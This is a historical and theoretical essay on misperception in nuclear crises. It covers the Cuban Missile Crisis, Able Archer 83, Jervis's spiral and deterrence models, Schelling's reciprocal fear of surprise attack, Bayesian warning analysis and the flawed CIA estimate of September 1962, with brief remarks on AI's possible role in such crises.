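# Misperception in nuclear crises: the Cuban Missile Crisis, Able Archer 83 and the risk from AI

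## The two episodes in outline

In the study of international politics, misperception is a wrong belief about what another state intends, can do, is doing or believes. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Pre-emption means striking first because one believes the other side is about to strike. A government can therefore start a nuclear war without wanting one if it wrongly concludes that war is coming anyway and that whichever side waits will lose its weapons.

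Much of the history on this subject comes from two Cold War episodes. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In November 1983 NATO, the American-led military alliance, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some people in Moscow may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. Both cases are relevant to the newer question of what would happen in such a crisis if AI systems gathered, interpreted or forged the information leaders act on.

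Hardly anyone doubts the danger of 1962, but historians dispute that of 1983. The US State Department's Office of the Historian, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, calls the earlier crisis the moment when the superpowers came closest to nuclear conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advises the White House on intelligence, concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The National Security Archive, a private research group that presses for the release of government papers, made those words public in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) and took them as proof that the scare was real. The historian Simon Miles, working largely from East European archives, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the story of a near-war is wrong.

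### October 1962

In the spring of 1962, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, came up with the idea of putting missiles in Cuba. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews five motives that scholars have proposed and ranks two above the rest. Khrushchev wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which a CIA-backed force of Cuban exiles had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. He also wanted to narrow a large American lead in long-range weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and some of them were not ready to fire. But it had more than 500 shorter-range missiles facing Europe, and moving a few of these to Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads that could reach the United States.

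A third motive was resentment. The United States had fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border. They were obsolete and added little to American strength, but Khrushchev took them as an insult and reasoned that if he had to live with missiles next door, President John F. Kennedy would have to do the same. Morgan regards this analogy as understandable but false, because it left out how much Kennedy feared looking weak to Moscow and to American voters. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, warned that nuclear missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead.

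The plan Khrushchev's colleagues approved in May called for 36 medium-range missiles, with a range of about 1,770 kilometres, and 24 intermediate-range missiles with more than twice that range. Crews stowed the missiles deep in the holds of cargo ships, kept soldiers below deck by day and unloaded at night. The first medium-range missiles reached Cuba on 9 September, and some 43,000 Soviet personnel were there by mid-October. The intermediate-range missiles never arrived because they were still at sea when the US Navy began its blockade.

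Their warheads did arrive, along with others that Washington did not know about. Strategic nuclear weapons can strike an enemy's homeland, including its cities and nuclear forces. Tactical ones have a short range, usually have less explosive power, and are meant for use on or near the battlefield. By Morgan's count, the Soviet Union shipped 164 warheads to Cuba, of which 60 were for the strategic missiles and 104 were for tactical weapons: cruise missiles and short-range rockets for use against a landing force, and bombs for six light aircraft. American officials assumed, correctly, that warheads for the strategic missiles were nearby. Any American invasion in October 1962 would also have faced the tactical weapons, but officials did not suspect that warheads for these were in Cuba. They learned of them only in 1992, when a retired Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana.

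Kennedy had warned publicly on 4 September against offensive weapons in Cuba, and US intelligence agencies estimated later that month that Moscow was unlikely to send offensive missiles there. On 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed missile launch sites on the island. A U-2 might have photographed them a month earlier, but on 10 September a small group of senior officials stopped direct flights over the middle of the island. They were nervous because one U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory and China had shot down another. The missiles arrived during the five-week pause that followed. Kennedy learned of the launch sites on the morning of 16 October.

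Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), which deliberated in secret for the next six days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy also leaned towards a strike at first. But the general who would have run it told him that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles, and it would certainly kill Russians. Kennedy settled on a naval blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because in law a blockade presupposes a state of war, and the milder term made it possible for the Organization of American States to support the measure.

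American forces meanwhile raised their alert level. The US scale, DEFCON ("defense readiness condition"), runs from 5 in peacetime down to 1, the highest readiness. Most forces went to DEFCON 3, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based long-range missiles, went on to DEFCON 2. Alerts are ambiguous, which matters in both episodes. Arming bombers and dispersing them to other airfields protects them against a surprise attack, but it is also roughly what a government would do before launching one.

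Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). On 24 October Khrushchev denounced the quarantine as an act of aggression and declared that his ships would sail on, though several turned back. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, answered that Moscow had given "the most explicit assurances" that it was sending no offensive weapons. They disagreed partly about what "offensive" meant. In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, compared the missiles to a cannon, which is defensive or offensive depending on how it is used, and insisted that everything in Cuba was there for defence. He also suggested a deal, writing that Soviet military specialists would no longer be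 needed on the island if the United States promised not to invade Cuba or support others who might, but he did not say outright that the missiles would be removed.

A second letter, which Moscow had also made public, arrived the next morning. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) now offered plainly to remove the weapons and asked the Americans to take theirs out of Turkey. Morgan reports that scholars are now sure Khrushchev wrote both letters, though for years the accepted explanation was that he had been worried and written the first alone, and that his colleagues had forced a harder line on him in the second. He had apparently seen a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that suggested such an exchange, and decided he could get more. That same day a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's authorization,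 one of several incidents that neither leader had ordered.

The settlement had a public part and a private part. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962) set out the public part, turning the vague first offer into definite terms. The Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations supervision, and the United States would then lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba. The telegram did not mention Turkey. That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador.

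Two participants wrote conflicting accounts of that conversation. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Robert Kennedy said that the president was ready to agree on Turkey but could say nothing about it in public, and that withdrawing the missiles would take four to five months. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, Robert Kennedy (1962) told the secretary of state that he had ruled out any deal. His typescript contains a sentence about settling the matter in four or five months, but someone has crossed it out by hand.

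Later evidence favours the ambassador's account. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the bases in Turkey and had handed back a letter from Khrushchev so that the exchange on Turkey would stay oral. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the bargain from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir. The United States took down the last Jupiter missile in Turkey on 24 April 1963 (National Security Archive, 2023), about a month later than promised.

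Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would dismantle the missiles. The quarantine lasted until 20 November, after he had also agreed to withdraw the light bombers. Kennedy misled even his predecessors about the terms. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* quotes a telephone call in which he told Harry Truman of the Turkish proposal, "We rejected that." So the first generation of writers on the crisis described a Soviet retreat in the face of American firmness, although the outcome was closer to a trade.

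### Autumn 1983

By 1983 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons, and relations were again very bad. Ronald Reagan, US president since 1981, had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had previously headed the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. His recorded views do not fully support either side of the later dispute. He deeply distrusted the Americans, but in 1981 he told the East German security chief that they were preparing for war without being willing to start one. In June 1983 he warned a visiting former American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil.

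The largest dispute was over missiles in Europe. The United States was due to begin deploying two new missiles there in November 1983, the Pershing II ballistic missile and a ground-launched cruise missile. A Pershing fired from West Germany would reach Soviet territory in minutes, so it was easy to imagine it as a first-strike weapon. The commander of the Soviet missile defence forces later described the new missiles as a "cocked pistol" at Moscow's temple. Soviet leaders had promised their allies that they would prevent the deployment, but they had failed.

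Two shocks followed. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had entered prohibited Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In late October American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a coup there, and many observers, including some in the West, began to doubt their assumptions about American restraint.

NATO's yearly autumn manoeuvres, known collectively as Autumn Forge, were under way by this time. According to the Nuclear Museum, the 1983 series involved about 100,000 troops, with over 16,000 Americans airlifted to Europe for its largest part, Reforger. Able Archer, which closed the series each year, was a command-post exercise for headquarters and communications staff, with few or no troops moving. From 7 to 11 November 1983, the staffs practised the move from conventional to nuclear war: how commanders request permission to use nuclear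 weapons, how political leaders grant it, and how the orders are sent.

The planners wrote a scenario in which "Blue", representing NATO, fought "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. In the version that Miles summarises, Orange fights proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen, then invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November crosses into West Germany using chemical weapons. These events were written background to the exercise. When the staffs began on 7 November, the imaginary war was three days old and Blue was already losing. In the scenario that the National Security Archive (2016) published, NATO commanders received permission on 9 November for "initial limited use of nuclear weapons". The limited strike failed to stop Orange, so the commanders requested wider "follow-on use" and carried it out before the exercise ended.

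A Soviet officer might have been suspicious of this exercise because the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover to bring troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. The archival evidence conflicts on whether anyone senior in Moscow did suspect NATO of doing the same.

### What a state can get wrong

A government in a crisis can misjudge the other side's intentions, capabilities, current actions, or beliefs about that government. These errors are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and remedies.

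Both sides had trouble reading each other's intentions in 1962. Kennedy and his advisers first thought Khrushchev wanted to trade the missiles for a Western withdrawal from Berlin, a subject he never raised during the crisis. Khrushchev was more convinced than his own intelligence analysts that an American invasion of Cuba was near. How wrong he was is arguable, because the CIA was running a covert programme against Castro, Operation Mongoose, and the US military had rehearsed an invasion. The clearest mistake about capabilities concerned the 104 tactical warheads. Aerial photographs can in principle correct a mistake of that kind, but they do not show why a country has deployed its missiles.

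The Korean airliner was a mistake about current actions. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, said that Soviet authorities had been convinced it was on a reconnaissance mission and would not have fired on a passenger plane. He had a strong motive to say so, but he was speaking privately to an ally.

The usual evidence about how leaders see their own side comes from Reagan. A week after Able Archer he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, and he later wrote that he had only begun to realise that autumn how many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. Neither passage mentions the exercise, but they show how easily a government that plans no attack can forget that its adversary does not know this.

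The evidence on all these points is uneven. For 1962, historians have Kennedy's secret tapes of ExComm, testimony from participants on both sides, and Soviet military papers, some of which the Russian defence ministry released only in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*. For 1983, the KGB's files remain closed, so the argument rests on a defector's recollections, American intelligence reviews that contradict one another, and the archives of Moscow's former allies. Theories of misperception and histories of particular warning systems offer some check on conclusions drawn from either case. The evidence on AI consists of descriptions of the systems armed forces and intelligence services use today, experiments in which people accept or reject a machine's advice, and simulated crises in which language models play the leaders.

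## Theories of how states misread each other

Much of the theory of misperception in world politics comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) set out fourteen propositions about how governments misread each other. He developed the subject in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Near the end of the Cold War, Jervis (1988) asked in *War and Misperception* how such errors might start a third world war. Other writers studied narrower problems: how one side's fear of attack feeds the other's, why governments miss warnings, and how a conventional war can turn nuclear without anyone planning it.

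### Spirals and deterrence

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two accounts of how wars begin. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight. The opponents would accept the status quo, and they may encourage the mistake by offering compromises that the aggressor takes for weakness. The standard example is Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, the two sides could have settled their differences, but each wrongly believes the other threatens its vital interests. Each arms and makes threats to protect itself, and the other takes this as proof of bad intentions. The standard example is Europe before 1914.

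A government that believes the first model will make clear threats early, because it expects concessions to invite attack. One that believes the second will try to reassure its adversary, because it expects threats to make the other side more afraid and therefore more dangerous. Sometimes both approaches would work and sometimes neither would, but a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare notes that often one works while the other makes things worse. The right choice depends on what the adversary wants, which is the hardest thing for a government to see. Jervis thought that the two camps in the American debate over the Soviet Union disagreed about Soviet intentions rather than about how international politics works. He complained that the spiral theorists offered little or no evidence for their assumption that the Soviet Union was basically defensive and frightened of the West.

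The Cuban Missile Crisis fits both the deterrence model and the spiral model. According to the deterrence model, Khrushchev doubted that Kennedy would act, so Washington should have warned him before the missiles were on their way. According to the spiral model, he was reacting to the Bay of Pigs and the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and a stronger warning might only have given him another reason to hurry. Jervis adds that the deployment surprised Washington partly because American officials assumed Moscow already understood that it was unacceptable.

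He advised governments that cannot tell which model applies to choose a policy that will not fail disastrously if their guess is wrong. The policy should combine firmness and a visible willingness to fight with promises and attention to the other side's interests. He admitted that neither statesmen nor academics had fully worked out how to do this. The settlement of October 1962, which paired military pressure with concessions, looks like an improvised version of such a policy.

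A spiral can also start without anyone being mistaken. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for situations in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The dilemma is worst when offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, faults the 1976 book for not spelling out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes spirals that come from the security dilemma from those fed by misperception. The two kinds need different remedies. Better information might correct a mistaken fear of NATO's intentions, but it would not have changed the Pershing II's short flight time.

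The two models do not cover every route from error to war. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, also lists military overconfidence, pre-emptive strikes and misjudgements about third states. Jervis points out that before both world wars, the combatants badly misjudged the neutral countries whose entry largely decided the outcome.

### Biases in reading an adversary

The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some of them printed in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People needed longer to identify these cards and at first often took them for normal ones. Once they had recognised one trick card, they spotted others much faster. Jervis drew his first hypothesis from this and similar work. He proposed that decision-makers fit incoming information to the theories they already hold, and do so more strongly when the information is ambiguous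 and when they are confident of the theory. He also thought that officials can explain away contrary evidence when it arrives in small pieces, but may have to reconsider when it arrives all at once.

He did not regard this as stupidity. No theory explains every fact, and a scientist who dropped a well-supported theory after each odd reading would make no progress. But the habit can also cause mistakes. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have shifted, crossed out his first observation and so missed discovering Neptune. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but by this account he was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Each man fitted ambiguous events into the view he already had, so a correct warning is weak evidence that the person who gave it used a good method.

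A second bias is to see the adversary as more centralised and deliberate than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and muddle behind their own government's decisions, but when another government acts, they see only the result. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands kept provoking one another. Each capital assumed that the other's agents were obeying orders, and grew more suspicious. The unauthorised shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba could easily have led Washington to make the same error.

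Governments are also slow to see that they look threatening. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the Chinese would not intervene because they understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that it must be implacably hostile, because they still believed it had no reason for alarm. The historian Herbert Butterfield wrote in 1951 that you may feel your own fear vividly, but "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". Reagan's surprise in 1983 that Soviet officials feared an American attack is a later example. The opposite error also occurs, though Jervis calls it rare. Before the 1973 war, the Israelis believed that Egypt was afraid of being attacked, when Egypt was preparing to attack them.

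These habits all lead governments to overestimate hostility, and Jervis thought that governments make this mistake more often than the opposite one. Suspicion can still be reasonable if mistaking an aggressor for a friend would be ruinous and mistaking a friend for an aggressor merely wasteful. Richard Perle, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, reasoned that if the Soviet Union was aggressive, America would need a build-up, and if it was not, America would only have wasted money. His argument depends on the Soviet Union not reacting to the build-up, but in the spiral model it would react.

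The error people usually mention is mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary reasons as one does oneself. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper accused Chamberlain of assuming that, because he wanted peace, Hitler must want it too. A Soviet analyst in 1983 would have made the same error if he had asked only what he would do in Reagan's place. Jervis considers a failure of empathy more common. Officials may know that the other side thinks differently and still overlook the pressures it is under, including those their own government has created. An American official who never asked how the Pershing missiles looked from Moscow would have failed in this way.

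Much of the evidence for these biases comes from historical examples and from experiments on individuals, often students. Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care. Researchers have since tested some of his ideas on language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in text, and his warning applies equally to them.

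### Fear of the other side's fear

A government can want peace, believe that its adversary wants peace, and still be in danger if it suspects that the adversary is frightened. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He asked whether small initial probabilities of attack could grow through a "multiplier" as each side added its fear of what the other feared, even if both sides were rational and understood their predicament.

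Suppose a government counts peace as a loss of 0, being struck first as a loss of 100, and striking first as a loss of 80, because the enemy would still retaliate with its remaining weapons. If the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p* and striking first has a certain loss of 80, so striking first makes sense only if *p* is above 80 percent. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons or the headquarters that control them, the loss from striking first might be only 40. The threshold would then fall to 40 percent, even though neither side had become more aggressive.

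The value of *p* depends on the enemy's fear. Suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and every 10 points of fear on one side add 5 points to the chance that the other will strike. The estimate then climbs from 10 percent to 15, then to 17.5, and levels off at 20. If every 10 points of fear add 8 instead, it climbs to 50 percent, well above the 40 percent threshold, and four-fifths of the danger comes from fear. No government could measure these quantities, but the example shows why strategists wanted weapons that could survive an attack. Such weapons keep the threshold high and give leaders time to wait. Air Force Magazine introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in December 1960 with a call for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at an alarm.

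Strategists use the term "crisis instability" for a situation in which striking first brings a real advantage. Putting missiles in silos and submarines reduced this instability, but Jervis reports that by the 1980s scholars had begun to worry that command and communication systems were vulnerable even where the weapons were not. He argued that a nuclear war was hard to imagine unless at least one side decided that war was coming anyway. Whether war is coming depends partly on what each side believes. To keep the peace, a government would have to convince its adversary both that it will not attack and that it does not expect to be attacked.

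Aversion to losses could make a leader readier to gamble in a crisis. In experiments, most people prefer a certain gain of $10 to a 20 percent chance of gaining $55. But when the choice is between a certain loss of $10 and a 20 percent chance of losing $55, most take the gamble, although it loses more on average. A leader who sees disaster as certain unless he acts might likewise act on a small chance of escaping it. Jervis thought the same aversion could also produce restraint, if the leader saw retaliation as the certain loss and waiting as the gamble. The experiments therefore do not predict whether he would act or wait.

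During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans seem to have been far from believing that war was inevitable. Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than even, and Jervis thinks he meant armed conflict of any kind rather than nuclear war. Exaggerated fear may even have helped prevent crises, since leaders who think that crises are uncontrollable have a reason not to start them.

Barry Posen, another American political scientist, studied a danger that arises after fighting has begun. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes a step towards wider war without expecting its act to have that effect. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982), a study of NATO's northern flank, he argued that a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions that they neither intended nor wished to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) argued that this pressure naturally accompanies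 land, sea and air warfare between nuclear-armed states, and requires neither a mindless accident nor a preference for nuclear war. An air force might, for example, bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, while the enemy relied on the same radar to detect incoming missiles. The enemy might then reasonably wonder whether the attack was meant to blind it to a missile strike.

### Signals, noise and base rates

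Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American government had many clues to the attack. In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter explained the surprise by distinguishing signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Some signals were lost among others suggesting that Japan would advance south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. The clues were scattered among several agencies, and nobody at the centre had put them together.

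Even a direct warning could fail. On 27 November Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, who considered sabotage the main danger, thought it meant sabotage. Jervis uses the episode to illustrate how misunderstandings arise when sender and receiver have different information and each assumes that the other knows what he knows. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions two further obstacles: earlier false alarms had lowered the Americans' guard, and their planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The planners' disbelief was an example of mirror-imaging. Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few familiar threats.

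Pearl Harbor teaches governments to take warnings seriously, but an analyst who treats every sign as a signal will see attacks everywhere. How much a sign should count is a question of probability, and Bayes' rule answers it. Take a warning indicator, an observable sign that makes an attack look more likely, such as unusual activity at enemy headquarters. Suppose that it appears in 90 percent of real attack preparations and in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. The rule is:

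chance of attack given the sign = (0.9 × base rate) ÷ (0.9 × base rate + 0.05 × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is how likely an attack is before anyone considers a warning sign. In this example, the sign appears in 90 percent of weeks when a state is preparing to attack and in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 per week, then 10,000 weeks will contain about one week of real preparations and about 500 ordinary weeks with the sign, so the chance of attack when the sign appears is about 0.2 percent. If the base rate is 1 percent, the sign will appear in 90 of the 100 weeks of preparation and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary weeks, so the chance is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent.

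So two analysts can agree on how strong the sign is as evidence and still reach estimates of the danger that differ about eightyfold, because they started with different beliefs. This is why Jervis was reluctant to call it irrational to interpret new facts in the light of old beliefs. Analysts would have to guess the base rate, since there is no record of past nuclear surprise attacks to count, and the 90 percent would also be a guess.

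If a second sign appears, equally reliable and independent of the first, the probability of attack rises from 15 percent to about 77 percent, because each such sign multiplies the odds by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05). But if the second report merely repeats the first, because two agencies heard the same rumour or one copied the other, the probability should stay at 15 percent. A long list of indicators can therefore contain very little evidence. This matters for RYaN, the Soviet-bloc intelligence programme that looked for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

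The 5 percent figure also holds only for ordinary weeks, not for weeks with a large military exercise. If busy headquarters appear in 80 percent of exercises and 90 percent of real preparations, seeing them raises the estimated chance of attack only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Jervis gives an example from April 1940, when the British and Norwegians detected German warships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic, and the course fitted that expectation as well as it fitted the invasion that followed. He advised officials to decide beforehand what evidence would count against their view and to have someone argue the unpopular case. He thought only a person trying to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice that ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba. This meant their cargo was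 bulky but light, and so almost certainly missiles.

Even leaders who know the correct probability of an attack still have to decide what to do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper on Pearl Harbor and the mathematics of warning, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. A 15 percent chance of attack might well justify sending bombers to other airfields, but would be a terrible reason to launch them. However, the other side may be watching those airfields for signs of an attack, and could mistake the move for preparation.

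### Objections

Historians usually diagnose misperception after they know how things turned out. Jervis noted that the view that later proved wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the right one, or more. Estimates of probability are even harder to judge, because a leader who gives an attack a one-in-five chance is not proved wrong when none comes. Jervis also noted that scholars write far more about wars than about peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately friendly governments see each other. He suspected that these governments get along more through routine than by understanding each other. If so, finding misperception before almost every war does not prove that misperception causes war.

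States' fears of each other are sometimes accurate. Hostility between Japan and the United States rose through the 1930s and ended in the American oil embargo and Pearl Harbor. In Jervis's view this escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict, though it looks like a spiral. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to accepting that dominance. The war also wasn't inadvertent by the test Jervis applies elsewhere, because the two states could not have avoided it without sacrificing their core values. Historians have had the same argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that France and Britain blundered into it over a trivial dispute, and Geoffrey Blainey answered that mastery of North America was at stake from the start. Khrushchev's fear for Cuba was exaggerated but not groundless, and it belongs somewhere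 between these positions.

Leaders also say things for effect. Jervis warns scholars to separate what a statesman believes from what he wants others to think he believes, and notes that some statesmen have no definite view until they need one to justify what they have already done. A government campaigning against a rival's new missiles, as Moscow was in 1983, has a reason to sound frightened whether or not it is. Private papers are better evidence than speeches, though officials also exaggerate to their superiors and allies. Costly military precautions that a government tries to hide are probably better still, because they have little use as propaganda.

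## Intelligence estimates before the Cuban crisis

A National Intelligence Estimate is an agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies, and a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) is one made on an urgent question. The agencies completed four such papers touching on Cuba between January and September 1962. In January they judged that Soviet bases in the region were unlikely "for some time to come". In March the CIA (1962) reported that the Soviet bloc was unlikely to give Cuba strategic weapons or to station combat units there, and in August the agencies repeated the point about combat units. In the fourth paper, SNIE 85-3-62, they again judged offensive missiles unlikely. They approved it on 19 September, ten days after the first missiles had arrived on the island.

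### The reasoning of 19 September

The analysts had to explain a large Soviet military buildup in Cuba. They had counted about 70 ships that had brought Soviet arms and construction equipment since mid-July, three or four times the total for the first half of the year, according to an essay by the political scientist Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution (2012). On 29 August a U-2 had photographed sites that Soviet crews were building very quickly for surface-to-air missiles (SAMs). The analysts also knew of new tanks, self-propelled guns and eight patrol boats with short-range missiles. They estimated that there were about 4,000 Soviet military personnel in Cuba, up from 350 early in the year.

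SAMs and patrol boats help an island resist attack, so the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. The analysts thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more types of short-range missile if it believed it could do so without provoking an American military response. They judged that medium- and intermediate-range missiles would bring Moscow "considerable military advantage", but thought a submarine base more likely. They considered both incompatible with Soviet practice and with Soviet policy as they understood it.

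The analysts considered the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba but rejected it, for reasons that Zegart takes from the body of the estimate. The Soviet Union had never put such weapons even in its satellite countries, and would have trouble commanding and controlling them. A missile force would need "a conspicuously larger number of Soviet personnel". Moscow would also almost certainly know that the move would provoke a dangerous American reaction.

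The argument from precedent was wrong because Moscow had briefly deployed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959. An American working group suspected this by January 1961, but its report played no part in the estimate, and Kennedy still told his advisers on 22 October that Cuba was the first such case. The argument about personnel was wrong because far more Soviet troops were in Cuba than the Americans knew. In the argument about the American reaction, the analysts correctly predicted how Washington would respond but wrongly assumed that Khrushchev would predict it too.

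The analysts' belief that Soviet aid was defensive also affected how they read individual finds. In early September they suspected that a site near Banes, in eastern Cuba, might hold missiles for use against ground targets. Their analysis of 13 September, included in the CIA's document collection *Prelude to Crisis*, describes two 30-foot launching rails that pointed out to sea, each connected to a tracking radar. These suggested short-range anti-ship cruise missiles. The physical evidence was good, but the analysts also supported this reading by noting that such missiles fitted the defensive pattern of Soviet aid so far. Their belief about Soviet policy helped them identify the weapon, which they could then treat as another example of that policy.

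In *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (War on the Rocks, 2017), Joseph Caddell of the US National Intelligence University points out that the aircraft, SAMs, cruise missiles and secretive cargoes fitted a conventional build-up and a nuclear one equally well. If so, Bayes' rule implies that this evidence should not have changed the analysts' estimate. Their conclusion then depended almost entirely on the base rate, which they took from past Soviet caution. They stated that reasoning, but did not tell their readers how little the new evidence added to it.

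### Kent's defence and the replies to it

Sherman Kent (1964), who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, published in the CIA's classified journal. He admitted that "we came down on the wrong side", but thought the evidence available at the time could not have supported the right answer. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before 14 October. Kent thought at most three of these should have made an analyst stop and think, and none of the three arrived before 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were mistaken.

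Others have counted more valid reports, though still very few. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, who headed the CIA, found eight among some 3,500 that claimed to have spotted missiles. PFIAB, the president's intelligence advisory board, found 35, or one in a hundred. Caddell adds that American intelligence had received more than 200 reports of missiles or atomic weapons in Cuba before January 1962. An analyst who took them at face value would have been wrong, because Khrushchev had not yet thought of sending missiles.

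Without direct evidence, Kent's staff relied on how Soviet leaders had behaved before. The analysts reasoned that these leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must know how strongly Americans felt about Castro, so they would surely not take such a risk "in Cuba of all places". Kent therefore blamed Khrushchev for much of the error. He wrote that his analysts had missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even claimed that events had partly vindicated them, since Khrushchev withdrew the missiles once he saw that he had misjudged the Americans.

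Zegart finds it odd to blame an adversary for being unpredictable, when the purpose of warning is to catch the unusual case. The word "mistake" is also open to doubt. Kent wrote before the secret bargain over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey became known, and that bargain makes it less obvious that no sensible leader would have tried the deployment. Kent also suspected an "aberrant faction" in the Soviet leadership, but the plan was Khrushchev's own and his colleagues approved it.

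Kent argued more persuasively against the alternatives. He said that if analysts warned of everything an adversary could do, their readers would either stop listening or become frightened and choose a disastrous policy. He was also sceptical of red teams, groups that try to think as the enemy would. One intelligence service had recruited former Communists for such a group, and they produced solutions that followed Marxist doctrine perfectly but that no Soviet leader would have considered.

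Michael Douglas Smith answered Kent in the same journal with *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). He rejects some of the usual criticisms of the analysts, because they did consider the alternative hypothesis. But he faults them for assuming that Moscow understood how angry Castro's revolution had made the Americans. As far as Kent's article shows, nobody tested that assumption. The analysts knew about the danger of mirror-imaging but did it anyway. Kent insisted that an analyst must see the world through the enemy's eyes, yet the Soviet leader he imagined was essentially a Western politician who spoke Russian and followed American public opinion.

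Smith wants analysts to write down their assumptions and compare rival explanations in a structured way. He claims only that this might have led the analysts to qualify their prediction, not that it would have changed anyone's view of Khrushchev. Since the evidence fitted both explanations, an honest comparison would probably have led them to admit that they did not know. Such an admission would have been a good reason to photograph Cuba more often in September 1962, although Kent thought such admissions useless to policymakers.

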